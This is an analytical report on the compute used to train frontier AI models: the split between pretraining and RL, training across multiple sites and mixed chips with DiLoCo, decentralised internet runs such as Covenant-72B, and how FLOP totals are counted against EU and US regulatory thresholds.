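Public figures on how leading developers divide compute between pretraining and RL are scarce and mostly indirect, but the direction of change is clearer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* recounts how OpenAI scaled up pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. After another tenfold increase for GPT-4.5, developers began applying large amounts of RL to existing pretrained models. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came only from training after pretraining. RL's share must have risen over that period, since the pretraining stayed the same. It may have fallen since, because SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems.

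Estimates of the compute used after pretraining differ widely between two models. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is roughly 20%. For Composer 1.5, a model from the programming-tool company Cursor, it is much higher. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports Cursor's disclosure that RL took more compute than pretraining the base model. Digital Applied presents this as typical of frontier labs, but a single example can't establish that, and RL easily exceeds pretraining when the base model took little compute to pretrain.

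Reported shares may also refer to money or chip time, which are poor measures of operations. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL, or 1% to 10% in their appendix. At the geometric midpoint of each range, the same money buys about two to seven times as many operations in pretraining as in RL. If a developer spent half its chip-hours on RL, RL would contribute only about 12% to 30% of the model's total FLOP.

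Denain and Wu find that a final training run, with all its stages, makes up a small part of research spending. They estimate the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese, in the most recent periods each company had disclosed. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These estimates have wide error margins, and they don't separate pretraining from RL.

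RL's share of a leading model's training compute could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to more than half. Epoch AI itself describes the data on RL scaling as thin. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their models' pretraining loss over time, but that measure does not depend on RL, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. More data may come out, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures meant to inform the public.

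### Power limits

Pretraining has begun to spread too, and the main reason is electricity. Epoch AI projects that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce (reported in PYMNTS, *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*). Epoch AI also found that US requests to connect a site of more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months. Utilities also hesitate to build for one huge customer that might go bankrupt. By November 2026, power and cooling limits were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*).

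Google has the clearest record of training across sites. It trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre, although Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. For Gemini 2.5, it split batches among several nearby buildings. Epoch AI says Google DeepMind has trained models across multiple campuses. SemiAnalysis describes three Google sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs, Iowa, one of the company's main regions, and another about 50 miles away. Google is linking these sites with high-capacity fibre. Other companies have published less. Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion and plans to train across several regions.

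To estimate how far one developer could spread training across sites, Epoch AI's study models 23 data centres in the eastern US, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and perform 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, 5,000 times the European threshold. A 4,800 km fibre ring would join them. A signal takes only 24 milliseconds to cover that distance, so the hard part is capacity. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times as much as a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost only about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the chips, and it would add at most five days to the run.

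The study shows that such a network is feasible on paper, but Epoch AI does not expect developers to prefer it. Long links add points of failure, and every site needs its own permits. A new training method might also need more communication than a scattered network could handle. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to connect them mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts. Developers are still building very large clusters. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster behind Meta's Muse models.

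### Rented and mixed hardware

Some developers train on hardware they don't own. MiniMax does all its research computing on cloud services, according to Denain and Wu, and Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically depended on larger technology companies to build their data centres. A developer that rents from several providers has several pools of hardware, often with different generations of chip. RL makes it easier to train across these pools, because the learner can stay on the best-connected cluster while the workers run on whatever is available elsewhere.

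Customers can now also rent several sites as though they were one. In October 2026 the provider WhiteFibre began selling a system that joins two data centres 83 km apart into a single cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). The product is a response to shortages of power, land and permits for large campuses.

Governments may find it harder to notice pools used for rollouts than sites joined for pretraining. Joined sites need large buildings and new long-distance cables, and their construction is hard to hide. Transformer's reporting suggests that a shift to RL could remove both requirements, since rollout pools can be smaller and exchange far less data.

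## How well does pretraining work across distant sites and mixed chips?

Pretraining across distant sites works well at moderate scale. The largest run over the internet that developers have described in detail produced a 72.7-billion-parameter model that is roughly as good as models of similar size trained in single clusters. The run used about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Google has also trained a smaller model across four regions of the United States. There is less evidence on mixed chips, and it comes mainly from one small test with two types of Google processors.

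All of these runs use DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. DiLoCo lets each site process many batches of text between exchanges with the other sites, whereas data parallelism requires an exchange after every batch.

### How DiLoCo works

Each site holds a complete copy of the model and its own share of the training data. One round of training has five steps:

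1. Every site starts from the same shared weights.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others. H is often between 30 and 100.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared ones, which gives the total change it made during the round.
4. The sites average their changes.
5. A rule called the outer optimiser applies the average to the shared weights, and every site continues from the result.

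Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, write this for M copies of the model roughly as follows:

Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m

Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / M

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Here θ_old is the shared weights at the start of the round, and θ_m is the weights of copy m after its H steps. An optimiser is a rule that turns a correction into a change in the weights. An ordinary optimiser does this at every step inside each site, while the outer optimiser acts once per round and treats the averaged change as if it were a single large gradient. The outer optimiser usually has momentum, so it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Simply averaging the copies instead gives noticeably worse models. Support for the method comes more from experiments than from theory, because the averaged change is generally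 not the gradient of any function.

A larger H saves more communication but gives the copies more time to drift apart. Charles and colleagues tried values from 1 to 300. Exchanging after every step (H = 1) gave the worst results, and above that the loss rose slowly as H increased. The rise was smaller for larger models, for which saving communication also matters most.

In simulations of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, data parallelism needs links between sites of about 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. DiLoCo with H = 100 needs about 34 gigabits per second, or 2 if the developer accepts chips that sit idle half the time. A large company could provide any of these links, but volunteers on home connections could not.

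### Compressing the changes

Sites can send smaller messages as well as fewer of them. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet in 2024, it stored each value of the weight update in 8 bits instead of 32. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) puts the total reduction in data sent between sites at 400-fold, because the messages were four times smaller and the sites exchanged them only every 100 steps.

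Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compressed far more aggressively to train the 72.7-billion-parameter model. Their software divides the change into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each block, or one value in 64. Each value sent takes 14 bits instead of 32, with 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position in the block. The compression ratio is therefore 64 × 32/14, or about 146.

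Each site stores whatever it did not send and adds most of it to its next change, a technique called error feedback. A small correction that keeps pointing the same way therefore builds up until it is large enough to send.

The saving is easy to work out for this model:

- 72.7 billion values at 32 bits (4 bytes) each come to about 291 GB. At 100 megabits per second, a fast home or small-office upload, sending them takes about six and a half hours.
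- After 146-fold compression the message is about 2 GB, which takes about 160 seconds.

Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes per round, so even at that upload speed they could send their own changes without losing much time. Receiving changes is harder because there is no central averaging. Each of the 20 participants has to download about 38 GB of compressed changes from the other 19, and the download grows with every participant who joins.

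Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds on average, over links limited to 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. These figures are inconsistent, because downloading 38 GB at 500 megabits per second takes ten minutes. They would be consistent if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times larger. In that case, participants had connections of about 4 gigabits per second, which are normal for a data centre but rare in a home.

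### Failures and mixed chips

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but each site still sends all its weight changes at once and waits for the others. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the model's weights into fragments and synchronises each at a different step, so the traffic flows steadily instead of in bursts. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. They must still keep pace with each other, so one broken or slow site delays the rest.

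*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes this last constraint. It divides the chips into independent groups called learners. A separate program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights. It collects each fragment of the weights from whichever learners are ready, combines the copies and sends the result back, while all the learners keep training. Learners that have processed more text since the last update count for more in the combination. A learner that has broken down is left out, and it catches up after repair.

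The gain grows with the number of chips. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. Douillard and colleagues simulated such a cluster and measured goodput, the share of the chips' time that goes into useful training. A conventional system that can continue on fewer chips reached 58%, and Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners reached 88%. Google's announcement, Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, shows a wider gap, 27% against 88%, but the lower figure matches a conventional system that cannot continue on fewer chips. Since conventional systems can be built to do so, 58% is the fairer comparison.

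Letting learners run at their own speed also lets them use different chips. The team tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners, four on each of two types of TPU. The slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% variation in speed to make the test harder.

| How the syncer combined the copies | Goodput | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
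| Waited for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceeded as soon as one was ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceeded after one was ready and a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

When the syncer never waited for other learners, every chip stayed busy but the model's quality fell, because the syncer was usually merging one learner's work at a time. Waiting no more than about one training step restored the quality and still kept every chip busy.

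This is good evidence that chips of unequal speed can share a pretraining run, but the test used only about 3×10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/30,000 of the European threshold, and all the chips came from one company, which also writes their software. The two large internet runs add little evidence because INTELLECT-1 used only Nvidia H100s and Covenant-72B specified Nvidia B200s. Pretraining across chips from rival makers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, remains largely untested in this work.

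Mixing chips also lets a developer borrow spare ones. In another experiment, Douillard and colleagues kept four learners running throughout and added up to twelve more at intervals, as a company might when its chips are idle at night. The total number of operations stayed the same. With all twelve extra learners, training took 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for data parallelism under the same pattern, and the model's scores did not drop. The run's FLOP total is still well defined, but the set of chips contributing to it changes from hour to hour.

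### Results against single clusters

The table compares the main runs. The compute figures come from the 6ND formula.

| Run | Sites and links | Chips | Compute | Quality against single-cluster training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters (2024) | Up to 8 data centres on three continents; 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second | Up to 112 H100s | 6×10^22 FLOP | Close to Meta's LLaMA-7B, below LLaMA-13B |
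| Charles and colleagues, 10 billion parameters (2025) | 1 to 4 copies; link speeds modelled | Google TPUs | 1.2×10^22 FLOP | Loss 0.2% lower with two copies, 0.3% higher with four |
| Covenant-72B, 72.7 billion parameters (2026) | Up to 20 participants over the internet | At least 8 B200s each | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | Better than a similar model on three tests out of seven |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5 billion parameters (2026) | 8 learners; failures simulated | Google TPUs | 3×10^22 FLOP | Text 69.8 against 70.1; vision 58.6 against 58.7 |
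| Decoupled DiLoCo, 12 billion parameters (2026) | Four US regions; 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for this model |

The comparisons in the second and fourth rows are the most informative, because in each the same team trained both models on the same data. The two internet runs had no matching model, so their developers compared them with models trained by others.

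Thirty contributors in five countries supplied chips to train the model INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in October and November 2024. Exchanging model updates took a median of 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread over three continents. The chips spent 96% of their time computing in the US-only setup and 83% across three continents. When four of the twelve machines dropped out at once, the team had to restart from a saved copy of the model.

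The finished INTELLECT-1 model scored 37.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, two 2023 models trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1 and 46.9. INTELLECT-1 is between them in size, so its score was a little low for its size. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it did worse than both.

Covenant-72B came closer to the models it was compared with. Lidin and colleagues compared it with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open research project LLM360, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. Both used somewhat more compute, about 5.5×10^23 and 8.4×10^23 FLOP by 6ND. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, ahead of K2's 65.5 and LLaMA-2-70B's 65.6. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6, behind their 82.9 and 84.3.

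Its lead on MMLU probably comes more from its data than from its training method. The model scored 62.5 before a final phase of training on carefully chosen text, about 1% of the total, raised that to 67.1. Developers have also learned a lot about choosing data since LLaMA-2 came out in 2023. The comparison shows that training over the internet doesn't ruin a model of this size, but it can't measure a moderate loss of efficiency.

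Covenant-72B's training run was also open to anyone. Participants coordinated through a blockchain, a shared public ledger, which rewarded them for useful work. In each round, a validator tested some of the submitted changes by measuring how much they improved the model on small samples of text. A change that helped more on random text than on the text assigned to the participant who submitted it got a negative score, since that participant had probably copied it. The software also scaled down unusually large changes so that nobody could dominate a round. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, and each round had 16.9 on average.

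The need for eight powerful chips kept out ordinary volunteers. DiLoCo requires every participant to hold a full copy of the model, so a larger model requires each of them to have more expensive equipment. To get around this, Pluralis Research has trained a model of 8 billion parameters by dividing its layers among the participants and compressing the data that passes between them. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) goes further by giving each block of layers its own training goal, so that a worker never needs the rest of the model. On a small text dataset, this method came within about 3% of the loss of ordinary training. In a simulated wide-area network, it matched fully synchronised training when 86% of the updates arrived in time but did much worse when only 22% did. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes another way to cope with late or missing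 messages, in which participants mix their weights approximately instead of agreeing on them exactly. None of these methods has worked at anything like Covenant-72B's scale.

### How soon could internet runs reach the thresholds?

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP (6 × 7.27×10^10 parameters × 1.1×10^12 tokens). That is about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a two-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

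In December 2025, before that run was complete, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, while the leading companies' runs were growing about fivefold a year. The largest decentralised runs were then about 1,000 times smaller than the leading ones. If those rates continued, the gap would shrink about fourfold a year and, by Epoch AI's calculation, close in about five and a half years, around mid-2031.

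The projection depends on both trends continuing, and Epoch AI examined two things that could stop the faster one: bandwidth and chips.

Bandwidth looks manageable. Epoch AI estimated that with stronger compression, INTELLECT-1's connections could have supported a model eight times larger. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so the compute would have grown 64-fold. Overlapping communication with training, as Streaming DiLoCo does, might double the model size again and quadruple the compute. Together these steps would raise INTELLECT-1's compute from 6×10^22 to about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold.

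Covenant-72B supports the first part of this estimate. It was seven times larger than INTELLECT-1, and its training used the chips' time more efficiently. But it trained on only about 10% more tokens, so it used eight times the compute instead of roughly fifty times. Lidin and colleagues were short of chips and had to extend the training schedule, because too few participants had joined to process the text on time.

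Epoch AI used earlier projects to estimate how many chips such networks could attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computer time to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, a 100-day run would use about 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, enough money for an AI site of about a gigawatt and a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that the fast growth could last three to six years.

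Those two conclusions don't match. At twentyfold a year, 50-fold growth takes about 16 months and 5,000-fold growth less than three years. The same growth would take about three to six years at fourfold a year, the rate at which the gap narrows. Unless the ceilings rise, decentralised runs would reach them before catching up with the leading companies, though the ceilings probably will rise somewhat as chips improve.

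The starting speed may also be lower than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch estimated that Covenant AI's network, which trained Covenant-72B, ran at 9×10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. But if 20 participants each process 11.8 million tokens in a 20-minute round, the 6ND formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives only about 9×10^16 FLOP per second, which would make the network closer to 3,500 times slower.

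The newer evidence also suggests slower growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came about 16 months later, which is roughly fivefold growth a year. Frontier compute is growing at the same rate, so the gap would not close at this pace. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and Epoch AI's longer record is stronger evidence. Still, Covenant-72B falls within the range of compute that Epoch AI had already counted for the largest decentralised runs in 2025.

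Open networks could cross the fixed legal thresholds years before they train anything close to the most capable models, because the frontier keeps moving. If the compute used in decentralised runs grew twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, a run would reach 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. At fivefold a year, it would reach them in early 2028 and mid-2029. Epoch AI does not expect the leading companies to train over the public internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres.

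Epoch AI also concludes that rules that rely on training taking place in large data centres can't control models that decentralised networks can train, so the size of those networks sets a lower limit on the size of models such rules can control.

### Extra operations and what they mean for a threshold

Training across distant sites can leave chips idle and can require more operations to reach the same quality. Only the extra operations change the FLOP total. INTELLECT-1's chips performed no operations while they waited for messages, so the delay lengthened the run without adding to its compute. But the delay would mislead a regulator who estimated operations from chip-hours. The chips ran at 43% of their top speed without any communication and 36% when spread around the world, so using the 43% figure for the worldwide run would overstate its total by about a fifth.

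The extra operations are harder to see, and the best evidence on them comes from the scaling laws that Charles and colleagues fitted to hundreds of small training runs. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that the loss L roughly follows

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of copies. The first exponent is negative because larger models have lower loss. The second is positive, so adding copies makes the loss slightly worse. With eight copies, the loss is 8^0.0116, or about 1.024 times as high as with one.

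A developer could make up for this by training a larger model. To lower the loss by that factor, the number of parameters must grow by 1.024^(1/0.0985), or about 1.28 times. The experiments used 20 tokens per parameter, so the data grow by the same factor and the compute by its square, about 1.6 times. Epoch AI interpreted the same study as showing a 1.5-fold compute penalty at eight copies.

Epoch AI extended that curve to 10,000 copies and got a penalty of about sixfold. This extrapolates from only a handful of copies, and Epoch AI itself calls the calculation naive.

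The penalty also shrinks as models grow, which a single formula doesn't capture. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% above that of data parallelism for the 35-million-parameter model but only 1.1% above it for the 2.4-billion-parameter one. Converted in the same way, the penalty falls from about 2.2 times the compute to about 1.25 times. For the 10-billion-parameter model, the penalty was about 6% with four copies, and DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism with two. The outer optimiser itself seems to help, since even a single copy trained with one reached a lower loss than ordinary training.

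Douillard and colleagues report no drop in quality with eight learners and up to 9 billion parameters, which fits this trend, but their benchmarks are too coarse to settle whether quality fell. A 25% difference in compute changes the loss by only about 1%, while some individual benchmark scores moved by several points between runs that should have been equivalent.

The penalty is probably small for one company training at a handful of sites, perhaps smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in compute estimates. It could be large for thousands of small participants.

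With open participation, some work is also discarded. In an average round of Covenant-72B's training, 24.4 participants submitted updates, but the system used updates from only 16.9 of them. If the rest did as much work per participant, the total was closer to 7×10^23 FLOP than to the 4.8×10^23 that went into the model. None of the laws specifies whether discarded work counts toward the threshold. The closest comparison is compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer then rejects, which the Commission does count.

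All of these effects make an accurately reported FLOP total overstate the model's capability. If training across many sites is half as efficient, a model that would take 6×10^24 FLOP on one cluster would take 1.2×10^25 and cross the European threshold without being more capable. With a sixfold penalty, a volunteer run on the scale of Folding@home would total about 2×10^25 FLOP but match a model trained with about 3.5×10^24 FLOP on one cluster.

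This overstatement of capability matters little if the threshold is only a filter. If crossing it triggers fixed duties, a decentralised project would have to meet them while a company that trained an equally capable model on one good cluster would not. If the threshold is a cap on training, the error is on the safe side, because the cap would stop scattered runs at a lower level of capability than concentrated ones.

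Lawmakers could correct the unfairness by discounting operations performed across many sites. But the right discount depends on the number of copies, the size of the model and the method, and it would shrink as methods improve. A discount would also reward developers for spreading out their training, which makes the total harder for others to check.

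## How can operations on different chips and sites be added into one total?

A developer can get a reliable total by counting the operations on each pool of hardware separately and adding the results. The number of operations a training stage needs depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes, and hardly at all on which chips are used. Mixed hardware causes errors when someone instead estimates the operations from the chips used, because that estimate depends on how fast each pool ran and how fully it was used. Disagreement about which operations to include in the total can cause errors at least as large.

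### The two methods in the European guidelines

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is a chip's theoretical maximum FLOP per second, and utilisation is the percentage of that speed the chips actually reach. One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours. With a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.6×10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

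The architecture-based method starts from the model:

C = number of full passes × operations per full pass

A full pass is one forward and one backward pass. For large language models this reduces to the 6ND formula.

The Commission accepts 6ND for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input text. Every modern language model passes this test by a factor of thousands if it is read literally, so the condition probably refers to the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. In a standard design, the attention operations that 6ND omits equal roughly T / (12 × width) of the 6ND count for a text of T tokens. With a width of 16,000, that is about 4% for a text of 8,000 tokens but about 50% for one of 100,000. Many newer models use forms of attention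 that need fewer operations, but a developer that runs RL on very long tasks could still undercount badly. Erben and colleagues also advise a more detailed formula if most training moves to sequences above 100,000 tokens.

Providers may use either method or another one, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers often have to make the estimate before training ends.

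The margin is small compared with how far the two methods can diverge. Erben and colleagues compared both estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures' product, but in their annex they recommend the harmonic mean. The choice can matter near a threshold. Estimates of 8.5×10^24 and 1.19×10^25 FLOP have a geometric mean just above the European threshold of 10^25 and a harmonic mean just below it.

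Reporting both figures is a weaker cross-check than it seems, because developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying tokens processed per second by operations per token and dividing by peak speed. If they put that percentage into the hardware formula, the chips and seconds cancel out and the answer is 6ND again. The two methods are independent only if the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as counters on the chips.

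Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. But in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute (2024), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls the architecture-based method more precise and often preferable. The Forum's argument is stronger for training spread over mixed chips, because a developer knows how many tokens each stage processed, and a forward pass through a given model takes about the same number of operations on an H100, an older A100 or a Google TPU.

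### A ledger for one model

The model with 300 billion active parameters from the earlier 6ND example takes 3.6×10^25 FLOP to pretrain on 20 trillion tokens. Suppose the developer then uses RL with 5 trillion tokens of rollouts. Each entry below is the number of tokens times the FLOP per parameter per token times 3×10^11 parameters.

| Stage | Tokens | FLOP per parameter per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
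| Pretraining | 2×10^13 | 6 | 3.6×10^25 |
| Generating the rollouts | 5×10^12 | 2 | 3×10^24 |
| Learning from the rollouts | 5×10^12 | 6 | 9×10^24 |
| Total | | | 4.8×10^25 |

RL makes up a quarter of the total, and the rollouts account for only 6%. The token count should include text the model reads during a task, such as the output of a program it has run, because reading also takes a forward pass.

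The location of the chips does not affect the total compute. If two distant sites each pretrain a copy of the model on 10 trillion tokens and combine their changes with DiLoCo, each site performs 1.8×10^25 FLOP, and the total is 3.6×10^25 FLOP, the same as if one site had done all the work. The Commission's rules support adding the two figures, because they include the compute used to produce any weights that a developer merges or averages.

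The ledger misses some work. If a machine fails and training resumes from a saved copy, the chips repeat some steps, and a count based on the planned number of tokens leaves these out. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours lowered chip efficiency by only about 1% when Meta trained Llama 3.

### The same total from chip records

Someone who has only chip records needs a utilisation figure for each pool. Suppose the developer in the example used these three:

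| Pool | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 16,384 H100s | 64 | 40% | 3.6×10^25 |
| Learner | 8,192 H100s | 64 | 20% | 9×10^24 |
| Rollout workers | 17,400 A100s | 64 | 10% | 3×10^24 |

The last two pools ran together after pretraining. Their utilisation is within the range that Denain and Wu assumed for RL. An outsider who applied the pretraining figure of 40% to all three pools would get 6.6×10^25 FLOP, which is 38% too high. This error in utilisation alone would be 27% of the reported figure, nearly all of the Commission's 30% margin.

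For mixed chips, the Commission tells providers to average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type, and to multiply by an average utilisation. It does not specify how to weight the utilisation. In the example, the two RL pools have an average peak speed of 5.3×10^14 FLOP per second. Averaging their utilisation by number of chips gives 13%, and the formula then yields 9.9×10^24 FLOP instead of 1.2×10^25. The result is about 17% too low because the H100s are faster and have higher utilisation than the A100s, so their share of the operations is far larger than their share of the chips.

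The error disappears if the provider calculates each pool separately:

C = (chips₁ × seconds₁ × peak₁ × utilisation₁) + (chips₂ × seconds₂ × peak₂ × utilisation₂) + …

The guidelines allow this, since providers can use any sufficiently accurate method.

The word "utilisation" can also cause errors because it has two meanings. Erben and colleagues use it for the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. In Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, "GPU utilisation" is the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all, including moving data. It can exceed 90% on a chip that reaches 40% of its peak speed. Entering 95% instead of 40% for the pretraining pool would raise the result from 3.6×10^25 to 8.5×10^25 FLOP. The Commission's annex does not define the term, but its 50% examples only make sense with the first meaning.

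Utilisation is hardest to guess for rollouts. A model generates text one token at a time, so the speed often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Two chips with the same peak speed can therefore produce rollouts at very different rates. This difference greatly affects compute estimates based on chip-hours but hardly affects those based on token counts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that compares chips for inference by memory and communication between chips, as well as by FLOP per second.

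### Why numeric precision matters

Chips perform more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers. For 10,000 H100s running for 100 days (8.64×10^6 seconds) at 40% utilisation:

- At the 16-bit rate, 10^4 × 8.64×10^6 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.4×10^25 FLOP.
- At the 8-bit rate, 10^4 × 8.64×10^6 × 1.98×10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.8×10^25 FLOP.

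Twice as many chips would give a total of either 6.8×10^25 or 1.4×10^26 operations, one below and one above the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. An inspector who knew the number of chips, the number of days and the utilisation would still not know whether the laws covered the model.

Utilisation and peak speed also have to refer to the same precision. For example, a chip might have a peak of 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision and 2×10^15 at 8-bit. If it performs 4×10^14 operations per second, it reaches 40% of its 16-bit peak or 20% of its 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by 40% would double the estimate.

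None of the four laws in force or about to take effect specifies a numerical precision for counting operations. The Commission's worked example uses the H100's 16-bit speed, but only as an illustration, since its rule counts every operation equally.

Counting all operations equally is defensible. The Forum recommends it because the number of operations is the main driver of capability, and Erben and colleagues report that training with 32-bit numbers produces only a marginally better model than training with the same number of 16-bit operations. Under this rule, a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training reaches the threshold with about half as many chip-hours. This is the right result if the 8-bit model is equally good for each operation, because the developer has then obtained twice as much useful computation from its chips. There is less evidence that operations at much lower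 precision are equally useful.

The rule could fail for BitNet, a family of models whose weights are single bits. BitNet replaces most multiplications with additions that take far less energy. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer could estimate such a model's compute with 0.16ND instead of 6ND. For the pretraining run in the ledger, that would cut the total from 3.6×10^25 to about 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. But they derived the 0.16 by comparing the energy each operation uses, which conflicts with their own advice to count every operation equally. It is also unclear whether additions on whole numbers count under the AI Act, which refers only to floating-point operations.

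Newer chips are widening the speed gap between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. In a 2026 reply on *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, compared with the usual factor of two. A Rubin chip therefore counts for 2.2 times as many H100-equivalents at 8 bits as at 16, so a developer with both types of chip must choose a precision before adding them into one total. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, uses 8 bits, which the commenter assumes is the usual precision for pretraining leading models. At that precision, Amazon's Trainium 2 chips run at 1.3×10^15 FLOP per second, so 300,000 of them match 200,000 H100s.

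Nesov's estimates show how hard it is for outsiders to work out what numerical precision a developer used. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Nesov had guessed that pretraining its Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 8-bit operations. To fit the new figure, he now supposes that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, that the models are smaller than he had thought, and that they trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Several combinations of these would fit the figure.

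Some chips do two jobs at once, such as training at 16-bit precision while generating text at 8-bit. Their monitoring systems can't separate the two jobs, so Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the lowest precision and accepting an overestimate. This could double the figure on H100s and multiply it by 4.4 on Rubin chips.

### How much the choice of rules changes the total

Even with perfect records, a developer has to decide what to include. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, so the other stages hardly affected the total. In the ledger above, pretraining makes up 75%, and realistic additions lower that share further.

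Suppose the developer had to generate 25 trillion rollout tokens to get the 5 trillion it trained on. The 20 trillion discarded tokens add 1.2×10^25 FLOP. Suppose also that it abandoned an earlier pretraining run after a third of the work, which used another 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

| What the developer includes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Everything | 7.2×10^25 |
| Everything except the abandoned run | 6.0×10^25 |
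| Also leaving out the discarded rollouts | 4.8×10^25 |
| Leaving out all rollouts | 4.5×10^25 |

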